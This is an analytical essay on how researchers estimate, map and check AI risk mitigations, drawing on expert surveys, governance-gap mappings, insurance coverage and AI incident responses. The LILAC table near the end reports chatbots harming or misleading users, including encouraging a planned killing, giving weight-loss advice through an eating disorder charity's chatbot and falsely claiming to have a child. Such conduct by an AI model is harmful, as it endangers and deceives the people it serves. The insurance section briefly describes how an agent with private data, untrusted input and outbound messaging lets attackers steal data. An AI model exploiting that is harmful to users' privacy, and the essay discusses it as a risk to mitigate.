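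Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel consists of specialists in AI risk, who may be worse at estimating probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes a much higher chance than the best forecasters do. If the panel's probabilities were all twice as high as they should be, the estimated reduction in risk from dangerous capabilities would be about 5 percentage points instead of 10, but the proportional reduction would be the same.

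The falls for different risks also cannot be added up. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release about the study, warns against combining the chances for different risks because the categories overlap. For example, a biological weapon designed with AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so adding the two falls, of 10 and 9 points, would count some of the same avoided catastrophes twice.

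### Why no single mitigation can take the credit

The clearest result is that experts gave lower estimates in the second scenario, with a statistically significant fall for all 24 risks. This shows that they expect additional effort to help. However, they were asked the same question twice, with mitigations added the second time, and few people would respond by raising their estimate.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may also have imagined different packages of policies, because the description of pragmatic mitigations was short. They kept it short deliberately, since more specific terms, such as a percentage of national income, might have anchored the answers on numbers that even specialists find hard to interpret.

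The experts' comments suggest that they did, and that the packages also varied from one risk to another. For discrimination, one expert assumed bias audits, more diverse training data, human oversight and basic compliance with regulations. For toxic content, another listed better filters, labels on AI-generated media and pressure from advertisers. A third, writing about dangerous capabilities, assumed controls on computing power and mandatory tests before deployment. A fourth expected much of the reduction in the risk from misaligned AI to come from slowing AI progress, which many people would not call a pragmatic measure.

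The fall in a risk's average severity therefore combines many experts' guesses about the joint effect of many mitigations. It cannot be divided among the individual mitigations, particularly since they may overlap. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's interactive *AI Priority Risk View* makes it easy to forget that these are guesses, because it ranks risks by "how much mitigations reduce" their average severity, as though the mitigations had already been tried.

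The figures do not clearly show which risks are easiest to reduce, either. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the larger falls among the highest-rated risks. Experts may think that mitigations work better against these risks, they may think that such mitigations are already under way, or the figures may have had further to fall. The results do not show which explanation is right. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which mitigations would work or how hard each risk would be to reduce, and they propose a separate Delphi study of mitigations to find out.

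The scale hides some effects. A mitigation that cut expected losses from $300 billion to $110 billion would not change the rating, because both amounts count as catastrophic. The levels are also uneven, since a loss of $100 billion and a million deaths both count as catastrophic. Two experts could agree on a 12% chance for environmental harm when one was thinking of economic damage and the other of deaths, and quite different mitigations may help in each case.

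Uuk and colleagues rated particular measures without estimating how much each would reduce risk, while Saeri and colleagues estimated the amount of risk reduction but not for particular measures. The two surveys are hard to combine because the first assumed strict laws and competent regulators, while the second assumed only cost-effective efforts. They also divide risks differently. The MIT subdomain for weapons and cyberattacks covers parts of two risks that Uuk and colleagues kept separate, so outside audits, for example, would have two different ratings for that subdomain.

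### The ratings for AI welfare

One of the 24 subdomains, AI welfare and rights, concerns how people should treat AI systems that might be able to suffer. The Delphi study's ratings for it are hard to interpret because the severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to democracy, and none allowed for an AI system as the victim. The researchers asked experts to use the column for human and civil rights and to adjust it for AI systems where appropriate.

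The experts found AI welfare difficult to rate, and several explained that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than a view of the risk. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts, published the data separately, and warned that its low ratings don't mean the risk is unimportant. The claim that every risk kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe is therefore better supported for the other 23 risks.

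The comments also show that experts were rating different risks. One thought current systems almost certainly cannot suffer, but that if they could, their suffering might far exceed that of farmed animals. Another worried that people might wrongly come to believe that AI systems have interests and make harmful decisions as a result. Legal protection for AI systems might address the first risk but could worsen the second. Because the experts disagreed about who might be harmed, the difference between their two scenarios does not show whether mitigations would help.

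### Testing one mitigation: filtering the training data

Experiments can avoid some of these problems because researchers compare what happens with and without a single mitigation. O'Brien and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an experiment on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A developer cannot check who downloads such a model or watch how they use it, and users can remove many of its safeguards by training it further.

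O'Brien and colleagues therefore intervened earlier, by filtering material about biological threats out of the text a model first learns from. They report that this gives the model a tamper-resistant safeguard, one that users cannot easily undo.

The result is relevant to the survey by Uuk and colleagues, in which some experts thought that users could recover knowledge that developers had tried to remove by unlearning. A model that never learned the material has less for users to recover. Some experts also feared that filtering would damage a model's general abilities, and some thought that a model might still work out dangerous knowledge from harmless material. One expected careful selection of training data to be more effective over the next two years than later, with more advanced systems.

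Filtering also affects only what a model learns in training. A user could still paste dangerous information into a prompt, and a model connected to the internet could look it up.

### From a test score to a risk

A model's resistance to tampering is only an indirect measure of the risk that someone uses AI to cause mass deaths. Even a test of what a model knows about biological threats is only a proxy for that risk. Filtering would prevent such an attack only if the attacker relied on the filtered model, had no other source for the same knowledge, and was held back by missing that knowledge rather than by a lack of materials or laboratory skill.

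Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people would attempt such an attack, and 30 of them would rely on an open-weight model for essential knowledge. If 20 of the 30 could find the same information with a search tool or another model, even a perfect filter would reduce attempts by only 10%, though the model's test score might fall almost to the level of guessing. If none of the 30 had an alternative, the same score would correspond to a 30% reduction. Testing the model alone cannot show which case is closer to the truth, because it doesn't measure whether attackers have alternatives.

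Risk models can supply the missing steps. A report by the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative on a meeting about setting levels of acceptable risk recommends quantitative models where possible, because they show what risk a system poses, not only whether it has a harmful capability (AIGI, 2025). They also show whether a mitigation lowers the likelihood of harm or its severity. Filtering acts on the likelihood that someone releases a pathogen. After a release, the number of deaths would depend on vaccines and hospitals, not on the filter.

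Experiments like this one are easiest for mitigations that change a model, because researchers can train two versions and compare them. They are much harder for risks such as power centralisation, because researchers cannot observe the same economy both with and without a new competition law. Researchers could compare countries with different laws, as economists often do, but the countries would differ in other ways, and the effects might take longer to appear than the five years covered by the Delphi study.

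## Finding the risks that lack proposed mitigations

Some risks may have few proposed mitigations for researchers to test. Since 2025, several groups have looked for these coverage gaps in laws, company policies and insurance products, and their results depend heavily on how they counted.

### How to count a gap

To find a gap, a researcher chooses a set of documents, records which risks on a list each document addresses, adds up the records for each risk, and decides what total is too low. The choices made at each step can create or hide a gap. For example, a researcher who chooses only company safety policies will probably find little about unemployment.

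The rule for deciding whether a measure addresses a risk matters just as much. In the invented example below, the researcher checks six measures found in a set of documents against three risks.

| Measure | Fraud | Discrimination | Environmental harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check customers' identities to prevent fraud | Names it | | |
| Close accounts that commit fraud | Names it | | |
| Compare error rates between groups to detect discrimination | | Names it | |
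| Commission an outside audit of each new system | Could help | Could help | Could help |
| Protect employees who report problems | Could help | Could help | Could help |
| Publish a yearly report on AI risks | Could help | Could help | Could help |
| Total under a generous rule (any measure that could help) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Total under a strict rule (only measures that name the risk) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

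Every risk has at least three measures under the generous rule, so there is no gap. Under the strict rule, environmental harm has no measures and is a gap. Discrimination has only one, so it is a second gap if the researcher decides that one measure is too few.

Both rules produce errors. The generous rule counts the outside audit as a mitigation for environmental harm, even though the audit might check only accuracy and not electricity use. The strict rule would leave out an instruction to buy low-carbon electricity if the document did not mention the environment, although the instruction's purpose is obvious. The generous rule therefore tends to hide gaps, while the strict rule tends to exaggerate them. Counting both ways shows which gaps depend on the choice of rule.

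### Mapping government documents

The largest search of this kind is a joint project of the MIT AI Risk Initiative and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It uses CSET's AGORA archive, a collection of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that deal directly with AI. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery et al., October 2025) describes a pilot that mapped more than 950 of these documents to the 24 risk subdomains, industry sectors and other categories.

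CSET explains that the team chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to code the documents after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. Six documents are too few to test how well a model recognises rare risks. If a risk appears in 1% of documents, the chance that it appears in at least one of six chosen at random is about 6%.

In the pilot, the subdomains with the most coverage were governance failure, security vulnerabilities in AI systems, and lack of transparency. AI welfare, multi-agent risks (harms that arise when several AI systems interact), and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort had the least coverage.

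The team published an update on 9 April 2026. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), it covers more than 1,000 documents and adds categories such as the stage of an AI system's life and whether a law is in force. The five subdomains with the most coverage are now system security, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, privacy, and lack of transparency. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists AI welfare, multi-agent risks, devaluation of human effort, power centralisation and environmental harm as the five with the least. The pilot and the update share most of their documents, so their agreement does little to confirm either result.

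The ranking of governance failure, meaning that rules and oversight do not keep up with AI, is doubtful. Almost any law about AI sets up some form of oversight, and a model can easily misclassify this as a discussion of oversight failing. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned readers not to rely on this result because the model did not capture the category well enough. The current version warns more generally that the model tends to overstate coverage in documents that use governance language. This error would hide gaps, so the short list of neglected risks is probably more reliable than the list of well-covered ones.

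Most of the documents come from the United States, a skew that also limits the AI Risk Navigator. Among the documents that would be legally binding, 43% are in force and 46% are defunct, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Defunct documents, such as bills that died in committee, count as much as laws in force.

The archive also counts sections of long laws separately. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* explains that a document may be an entire law or one AI-focused part of a longer text. Many of the enacted American laws in the archive come from the annual acts that authorise defence spending, so they often concern the military. One defence act with ten sections on AI could therefore add ten documents to the count for system security and none to the count for unemployment.

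### From mentions to measures

A document can mention a risk without proposing anything to reduce it. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters, using the project's scores for 684 proposed and enacted federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

Each document has a score from 1 to 3 for each subdomain. A 1 means that it does not mention the risk, a 2 means that it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and a 3 means that it describes measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more. For 13 of the subdomains, the table gives a generous count of the documents that scored 2 or 3 and a strict count of those that scored 3.

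| Risk subdomain | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures | Detailed share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 | 40% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 | 27% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 | 16% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 72 | 44% |
| Toxic content | 38 | 17 | 45% |
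| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 26% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 | 19% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 1 | 5% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 | – |

The table leaves out fraud and weapons because Hung and colleagues print the two risks with their definitions swapped, so it is unclear which count belongs to which risk.

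Toxic content, AI pursuing its own goals and environmental harm each appear in 38 documents, but 17 documents describe detailed measures against toxic content and only two do so for environmental harm. Competitive dynamics ranks fourth of the 24 subdomains by mentions but ninth by detailed measures. American documents often refer to an AI race, but few describe how to address the risks it creates.

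The number of gaps also depends on the threshold, and someone could choose a reasonable threshold to report either few or many. If a gap is a risk that no document mentions, AI welfare is the only one. If a gap is a risk for which no document describes detailed measures, devaluation of human effort also counts. Four subdomains appear in fewer than 5% of the documents and ten in fewer than 10%.

Hung and colleagues suggest that socioeconomic risks get little attention because people disagree about what a fair distribution of wealth or work would be, the risks affect many groups at once, and responsibility for them is unclear. Multi-agent risks are new and technical, and the law on who is responsible for an AI agent's actions is still undeveloped. Risks that match an established field of regulation, such as privacy, are easier to write rules for.

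### Comparing coverage with need

Instead of choosing a fixed threshold, a researcher can compare the attention a risk receives with the attention it seems to need. Hung and colleagues do this for 14 sectors of the economy, using ratings from the MIT Delphi study in which experts judged how vulnerable each sector is to each risk, from 1 to 5. For each pair of a risk and a sector they calculate:

difference = (vulnerability − 1) ÷ 4 − share of the documents on that risk that mention the sector

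Suppose that experts rate a sector's vulnerability to a risk at 4.6, which rescales to 0.9, and 40% of the documents on that risk mention the sector. The difference is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. A second version of the score also accounts for detail. It replaces the share with √(share × adjusted depth), where adjusted depth is 0.1 + 0.9 × the proportion of those documents that describe detailed measures. If only 10% of them do, adjusted depth is 0.19, the 0.4 becomes about 0.28, and the difference grows to 0.62.

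In the more detailed comparison, finance and health care have the largest gaps between expert ratings and document coverage. Experts gave finance a median rating of 5, the highest possible, for 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30% of the documents on any risk domain mention finance. A risk can therefore have many mitigations overall but few for the sector that most needs them.

This method replaces one arbitrary choice with another, because there is no reason to treat a vulnerability of 0.9 as equivalent to a mention in 90% of documents. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this and use the scores only to rank sectors. They also point out that finance and health care are already heavily regulated. AGORA mostly excludes general laws, so a banking rule that applies equally to loans decided by people and by software would not appear, even if it protected borrowers well.

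### One company's framework

The same risk list can show what a single policy leaves out. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, September 2025) maps the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework onto the 24 subdomains. The framework sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars.

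OpenAI prioritized three kinds of capability in that version: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Coggins and colleagues match these to three subdomains: weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and governance failure. They base the governance failure match on a passage about AI advancing faster than the company can oversee it. A stricter reader might have put self-improvement only under dangerous capabilities and counted two subdomains.

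They found that the framework calls for research, but not systematic evaluation, on three more subdomains: competitive dynamics, AI pursuing its own goals, and lack of capability or robustness. It sets no priority for the other 18, which include discrimination, privacy, false information, fraud, environmental harm and multi-agent risks. It only partly covers even the weapons subdomain. OpenAI planned to evaluate chemical and biological capabilities but only to research nuclear and radiological ones, and the framework includes no plans to evaluate or research autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

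Counting every mention of a risk as coverage can be misleading, as the entry for competitive dynamics shows. It refers to a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. Coggins and colleagues still think the clause makes the company more tolerant of dangerous releases. A researcher who counted mentions would therefore credit the framework for a clause that may make the race between developers worse.

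Many of the 18 omissions follow from the framework's purpose. OpenAI selected risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Discrimination would probably not qualify, because it predates AI and usually builds up through many small decisions. OpenAI also tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, invented facts, disallowed content and deception outside the framework. The mapping therefore shows which risks OpenAI's formal procedure for severe harm covered, but is weak evidence about which risks the company ignored. Still, Coggins and colleagues note that the framework offers no specific guidelines on safeguards for the risks it leaves out.

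Their other test, which is stricter than any rule for counting measures, is whether the framework demands an action or merely allows or requests it. They conclude that it demands no evaluation, because the chief executive appoints the internal safety group and can reject its recommendations. A board committee could reverse such decisions, but the chief executive was one of its leaders at the time. By this standard, all 24 risks are gaps. That is a serious criticism of the framework as a safeguard, but it does not help anyone decide which risks need more work.

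The results apply only to the April 2025 text, so the mapping needs to be redone for each revision. The earlier version of the framework also covered persuasion, a category in which OpenAI had rated its o1 model a "medium" risk. Persuasion is not among the three priorities of April 2025, so a mapping of the earlier version could have given a different list of omissions.

### Recording why a cell is blank

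A blank cell in a link table can mean several things. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this ambiguity by giving some of those meanings separate codes. Its matrix links 55 AI perils to 26 insurance items, using public information up to May 2026. The perils include invented facts, fraud with faked video, and attacks that hide instructions in a web page. Fourteen of the items are insurance products made for AI, six are older kinds of policy, such as cyber insurance, and six are clauses that exclude AI or signs that insurers will soon add such clauses.

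Insurance does not stop an accident, but it reduces the financial impact on the insured company. Each of the 1,430 cells has one of four codes:

| Code | Meaning | Cells | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Public material states that the product covers the peril | 243 | 17.0% |
| Silent | The policy neither clearly covers nor excludes it | 127 | 8.9% |
| Excluded | The policy or clause rules it out | 91 | 6.4% |
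| Not applicable or no public position | The product is unrelated, or there is too little evidence | 969 | 67.8% |

An ordinary link table would fill in only the affirmative cells and leave the rest blank. The separate codes for silent and excluded cells matter to a company buying insurance, because a silent policy might pay after a dispute, while an excluded peril calls for a different policy or a way to avoid the loss. Two of the exclusion clauses account for 72 of the 91 excluded cells, so the total mostly reflects how broadly two kinds of insurer have worded their exclusions.

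The fourth code still combines two situations. Some cells are blank because the policy is irrelevant to the risk, as a policy for faked videos is to a model whose accuracy slowly declines. These blanks are harmless, but a cell left blank because the insurer has not published its position is a gap in the evidence. Over two thirds of the cells have this code, so separating the two situations would make the matrix considerably more useful for finding gaps.

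Leung and colleagues also overestimate coverage by design. They count a statement in marketing material as affirmative cover, although the contract may be narrower, and they describe their count as an upper limit. However, three people coded each cell independently, and the team settled any remaining disputes by choosing the more conservative code.

They also explain why some perils have no affirmative cover, for reasons that a count of policies would not distinguish. One is the combination of an AI agent's access to private data, its exposure to untrusted material and its ability to send messages out, which lets attackers steal the data. They argue that the company should first remove one of these three conditions. Another is exaggerating a product's use of AI to investors, which is excluded because insurers have long refused to cover deliberate wrongdoing. A third is the failure of a model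 on which thousands of companies depend. Insurers rely on losses being mostly independent, and such a failure could produce claims from all those companies at once, so the response would have to come from the insurance market as a whole.

### Risks that come out thin in several sources

A gap is more convincing if it appears in sources that used different documents and different risk lists. The government map and the OpenAI study both use the MIT subdomains, but a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, uses its own list of 29 risk subcategories. It scores 21 prominent laws, voluntary frameworks, declarations and company policies on each subcategory, from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (measures with enforcement). The average of the 609 scores is 0.64, and only 2% are 3s, nearly all of them for two EU laws.

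The next table compares the three sources. A dash means that the post gives no clear result for that risk.

| Risk | Detailed measures in 684 US federal documents | OpenAI's April 2025 framework | The 21 governance documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 1 | Omitted | Thin |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 7 | Omitted | Thin |
| Devaluation of human effort | 0 | Omitted | – |
| Environmental harm | 2 | Omitted | – |
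| Multi-agent risks | 1 | Omitted | No matching category |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | Omitted | – |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 10 | Research only | Highest-scoring group |
| Privacy | 48 | Omitted | – |

Power centralisation and the effects on jobs are the strongest candidates for gaps, because they get little coverage in all three. Power centralisation was also among the risks that experts in the Delphi study expected to stay high after mitigation. The post argues that governance documents mostly address risks for which companies and regulators already have tools, such as safety tests, while addressing unemployment would need coordinated action by labour ministries, schools and welfare systems.

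The evidence that devaluation of human effort, environmental harm and AI welfare lack proposed mitigations comes mainly from AGORA. OpenAI's omission of them adds little, since its selection criteria would have excluded most slow or diffuse harms. There is some indirect evidence of the same gap for multi-agent risks. The post reports that autonomous agents did not fit any of the 29 subcategories, and suggests that the documents do not yet treat them as a separate risk.

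The risk of AI pursuing its own goals looks neglected only in the government documents. Alignment and control is the highest-scoring group in the post, at 1.04 out of 3, largely because of company policies. Anthropic's policy scores 2.3 on this group and the EU AI Act 1.3. But one entry in the group, monitoring for deceptive alignment (where a model only appears to share its developers' goals), scores close to zero across all 21 documents. Monitoring is a remedy rather than a risk, so the low score shows only that the documents do not require that remedy.

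OpenAI's framework is the only one that omits privacy. It is also the only one that omits security vulnerabilities in AI systems, which appear in more federal documents than any other subdomain. Both gaps reflect the framework's purpose.

### What a low count may mean

Anyone who finds a low count still has to work out why, because the remedy depends on the cause. If nobody has proposed a mitigation, researchers need to invent one. AI welfare is perhaps the clearest candidate, since none of the 684 federal documents mentions it, but these are American government texts, and philosophers or AI companies may have made proposals elsewhere. Showing that no proposal exists would require searching everywhere one could plausibly appear, which none of these studies attempted.

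Some risks have few measures of their own but benefit from general ones. An emergency shutdown procedure could limit the damage when several AI agents set off a chain of failures, even if its designers never considered multi-agent risks. A researcher has to check whether the general measure would work in each case. Testing a single agent, for example, would probably miss two companies' pricing agents learning to keep prices high together, so listing testing as a general measure overstates how well it covers multi-agent risks. Extending an existing measure may close such gaps.

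Other risks, such as environmental harm, have measures outside the chosen documents. Only two of the federal documents describe detailed measures for it, but the catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues contains three measures. General laws on power stations would also limit the harm without mentioning AI. Anyone who finds a low count in AGORA should therefore search energy and environmental law before calling for new rules.

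Finally, some risks are largely beyond the power of the organisations whose documents a researcher has chosen. A developer can promise to share its profits, but no company can stop its competitors from merging, and the forum post expresses doubt that any company would write binding rules about its own market concentration. A search of company policies will therefore find little about power centralisation, however many policies it covers. Government documents are the better place to look, but the count there is also low, with one detailed treatment among 684. This may not be a real gap, because governments usually limit corporate power through competition law, which applies to all industries and so falls mostly outside AGORA. A researcher would need to examine whether existing competition law can deal with an AI company whose power comes from its control of computing capacity and models.

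## Which measures are taken after AI incidents

News reports of AI incidents show what companies, courts and governments do after an AI system has caused harm, whereas laws, company policies and expert surveys show what people recommend or promise. In *When AI Fails, What Works?* (March 2026), Popchanovska and colleagues compared the responses described in such reports with the MIT taxonomy of mitigations and concluded that many of them do not fit it.

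The study used 9,705 news articles from three public collections. The AI Incident Database accepts public submissions that editors review. The AIAAIC Repository records controversies over AI, algorithms and automation. The AI Incidents Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gathers news reports from around the world in near real time.

### From news articles to types of response

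Popchanovska and colleagues first extracted the responses by giving each article to GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, and telling it to report only what the article explicitly stated. The model found responses in 6,902 articles, or 71%. (The paper also gives this number as 6,893 and does not explain the difference.) For example, the model extracted nine statements from a *Daily Mail* article about disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app, including that YouTube had apologised, removed more than 50 users' channels, stopped running advertisements on more than 3.5 million videos, and begun using machine learning to find the most harmful content.

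Some of the nine statements do not describe actions. One is YouTube's assurance that it acts quickly when it discovers inappropriate content, and another is a promise that thousands of people would work around the clock.

In the second step, the model grouped the statements into draft classes. It could process only a limited amount of text at once, so it worked in batches of 2,000 incidents and produced a separate draft for each. One class from the AI Incident Database was "Service and feature shutdowns or rollbacks", which included taking a service offline and removing an app from stores. YouTube's removal of videos from the children's app might belong in a class like this, but the paper does not follow the example beyond the first step.

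In the third step, the researchers manually compared the draft classes with the MIT types and grouped the draft classes that did not match into new types. GPT-5-mini then labelled each article with up to five types from the extended list. It assigned 23,994 labels, or about 3.5 per article.

### The nine new types

The extended taxonomy has four new categories, which contain seven new types, and two new types in existing categories. The last column below comes from comparing the definitions in the two papers and is not part of the study.

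| Category | New type | Examples | Closest existing MIT type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective and restrictive actions | System and feature restrictions | Removing a feature, withdrawing a model | Incident response and recovery |
| | Usage and access limitations | Halting deployment in one country | Access management |
| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions | Court and law enforcement interventions | Lawsuits, injunctions | None |
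| | Regulatory policy and legal mandates | Fines, new legislation | None |
| Financial, economic and market controls | Financial and compensation remedies | Compensation, sanctions | User rights and recourse |
| | Market access restrictions | Bans on buying a product, voluntary halts to sales | None |
| Avoidance and denial | Denial and defensive actions | Denying responsibility, refusing to remove content | None |
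| Operational process (existing) | Incident investigation | Root cause analysis, internal reviews | Testing and auditing |
| Transparency and accountability (existing) | Training and supportive measures | Staff training, counselling for victims | None |

Several of the additions overlap with existing types. Saeri and colleagues list emergency shutdown and rollback procedures under incident response, and bans on high-stakes applications under access management. The new types could be defended on the grounds that they describe what somebody did, whereas the MIT types mostly describe preparations. A company may have a shutdown procedure that it never uses, or withdraw a chatbot without having a procedure for it. But this is a difference in timing, and most of the MIT types could be divided in the same way.

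The legal types are a clearer addition, because most of the MIT taxonomy describes what developers and deployers do themselves, while after an incident other people often force them to act. The training type also fills a known gap, because the MIT team could not classify a programme to teach staff about AI.

### Checking the 67% figure

Popchanovska and colleagues report that their new types increase the taxonomy's coverage by 67%. They assigned 9,629 labels from the new types and 14,365 from the existing ones:

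9,629 ÷ 14,365 = 0.67

This is the ratio of new labels to old ones. A reader could easily take it to mean that two thirds of responses fell outside the MIT taxonomy, but the share of all labels that belong to new types is smaller:

9,629 ÷ 23,994 = 0.40

Even the 40% depends on how the researchers separated new types of measures from existing ones. If half of the new labels were assigned to existing types, such as incident response, the share would fall to 20%.

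The label counts also reflect news coverage rather than the number of incidents. Popchanovska and colleagues processed the three collections separately and do not describe merging duplicates, so a widely reported failure could count several times. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used later versions of the same collections, merged records of the same event, and left out reports in which no harm had occurred or AI had not contributed to it.

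GPT-5-mini extracted the responses, drafted the classes and applied the final labels, so a systematic error could affect every stage. For example, if it treated promises as actions during extraction, those promises would also have shaped the classes. The researchers reviewed 300 randomly chosen articles by hand and revised their prompts until they were satisfied with the results, but they do not report how accurate the final labels were. Different prompts changed each category's share of the labels by only 1–3%, which shows that the model was consistent, but it could still have made the same errors with every prompt.

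Allmendinger and colleagues had two Claude models code incidents independently, and a person checked 100 of the incidents. Cohen's kappa between the person and the main model was 0.92. The codes described incidents rather than responses, so this figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the response study's GPT-5-mini labels, but that study could have reported a similar check of them.

### Responses that do not reduce a risk

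Denial is not a mitigation if a mitigation is an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. Denying responsibility does not make a company's system safer, and it may delay a repair. Popchanovska and colleagues themselves describe denial as a way to limit liability rather than to reduce the underlying harm. It may lower the company's risk of paying damages, but not the risk to the people its system has harmed. "Taxonomy of responses" would be a clearer name for the whole list, since only some of the responses are mitigations.

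One case could fall under all four new categories, since it involved a defensive argument, a legal ruling, compensation and a restriction. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount for bereaved travellers. As Stanley and Lettie (2024) recount in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, the airline argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. A tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay compensation. According to Popchanovska and colleagues, Air Canada then suspended the chatbot. The compensation made up for some of the passenger's loss, but only the suspension directly prevented the chatbot from misleading other passengers. The ruling may also have made other companies more careful, though nobody has measured that effect.

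The single denial type combines several ways companies avoid responsibility. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system or the organisation behind it, and found six strategies: denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, restricting people's ability to complain, justifying the algorithm, avoiding scrutiny, and making strategic concessions or delaying. Strategic concessions are the hardest to catalogue, because in a news article they may look exactly like mitigations.

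Legal responses can also have no effect. Pi and colleagues report that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, did not comply with fines under European data protection law because it had no offices or assets in the European Union. Counting these fines as mitigations in a catalogue would overstate their effect.

### Who responds

AI companies may act after incidents much less often than the 71% of articles with a response suggests. An earlier study, *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), examined all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. The database's editors had tagged a response for only 48 (5%). Of the 163 reports with this tag, only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had made on its own initiative.

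The two figures differ mainly because the studies count different things. The database's editors meant to tag public acknowledgements by the organisation responsible, while Popchanovska and colleagues counted any response by anyone that the article mentioned. In one incident from the earlier study, students at a New Jersey high school circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates. Parents organised meetings, the school promised to teach students about AI misuse, the police investigated, and state legislators committed to drafting a law. All of these count as responses under the broader definition, but none came from the image tool's developer, who was unknown.

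Richards and colleagues also found that the official statements expressed an intention to learn without explaining what would change. Other companies blamed someone else. When a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for its developer pointed out that customers could adjust it.

The response may depend on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but it opened a formal investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative and warn that news coverage favours surprising and controversial events. A type of response may be common in these collections only because journalists like to report it.

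### Which responses go with which risks

Popchanovska and colleagues report how often each type of response occurs, although they present their study as linking failures to remedies. The paper has no table of responses by risk, so readers cannot tell whether companies respond differently to privacy failures than to false information.

Somebody could build such a table from existing data. The researchers have released their dataset, and the MIT group has already classified incidents from the AI Incident Database by risk. Matching the two would show what people usually do after each kind of harm, at least for the incidents in that database.

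Stanley and Lettie at MITRE, which also publishes ATLAS, created LILAC, a resource that links risks from public chatbots to strategies for reducing them. A keyword search of the AI Incident Database returned 135 incidents, and they kept the 52 in which a chatbot's output had led, or could have led, to harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes LILAC as an analysis of 135 incidents, but that is the number before this selection.

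Stanley and Lettie sorted the problems into ten risks. They then compiled 30 strategies from a separate survey of research papers, commercial tools and conversations with experts, so the strategies are not a record of what companies did after the 52 incidents. The table below counts how many strategies they link to each risk, and the examples are incidents from their list.

| Risk | Example | Linked strategies |
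|---|---|---|
| Bad or unhelpful advice | An eating disorder charity's chatbot gave weight-loss advice | 25 |
| False information | Air Canada's chatbot misstated a refund policy | 22 |
| Biased statements | None in the database | 19 |
| Toxic or disrespectful content | Tay posted racist messages | 16 |
| Filling an inappropriate role | Meta's chatbot claimed to have a child in a parents' group | 14 |
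| Leaks of sensitive data | ChatGPT showed users the titles of other people's chats | 9 |
| Emotional bonds | A Replika chatbot encouraged a man planning to kill Queen Elizabeth II | 8 |
| Serving as an object of abuse | Replika users posted violent role-play | 7 |
| Unintended commitments | A car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a car for $1 | 6 |
| Help with malicious acts | Criminals used ChatGPT to write malware | 6 |

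The grid has 132 links in 300 cells, so it distinguishes between risks better than a grid with a tick in nearly every cell. Stanley and Lettie recorded a link if they found evidence of somebody applying the strategy to that risk, or if they could explain to each other how it might reasonably help. The table does not show which reason applies to a given link, and neither reason establishes that the strategy works.

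Website disclaimers are linked to eight of the ten risks, but according to a footnote in the same report, controlled studies do not support the idea that they encourage responsible use. When New York City's chatbot gave answers that conflicted with city policy and could have led users to break the law, the city nevertheless added a disclaimer and described the launch as a period of testing.

The 30 strategies do not include withdrawing the chatbot, although companies often did so. At least six incident descriptions mention somebody removing, shutting down or pausing a chatbot or its faulty part. The eating disorder charity, for example, shut its chatbot down. For the same kind of problem, Stanley and Lettie suggest rejecting questions on certain topics, giving preapproved answers to others, and having an expert check responses, all of which would let a chatbot stay online. LILAC is therefore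 more useful for designing a chatbot than for deciding what to do when it fails.

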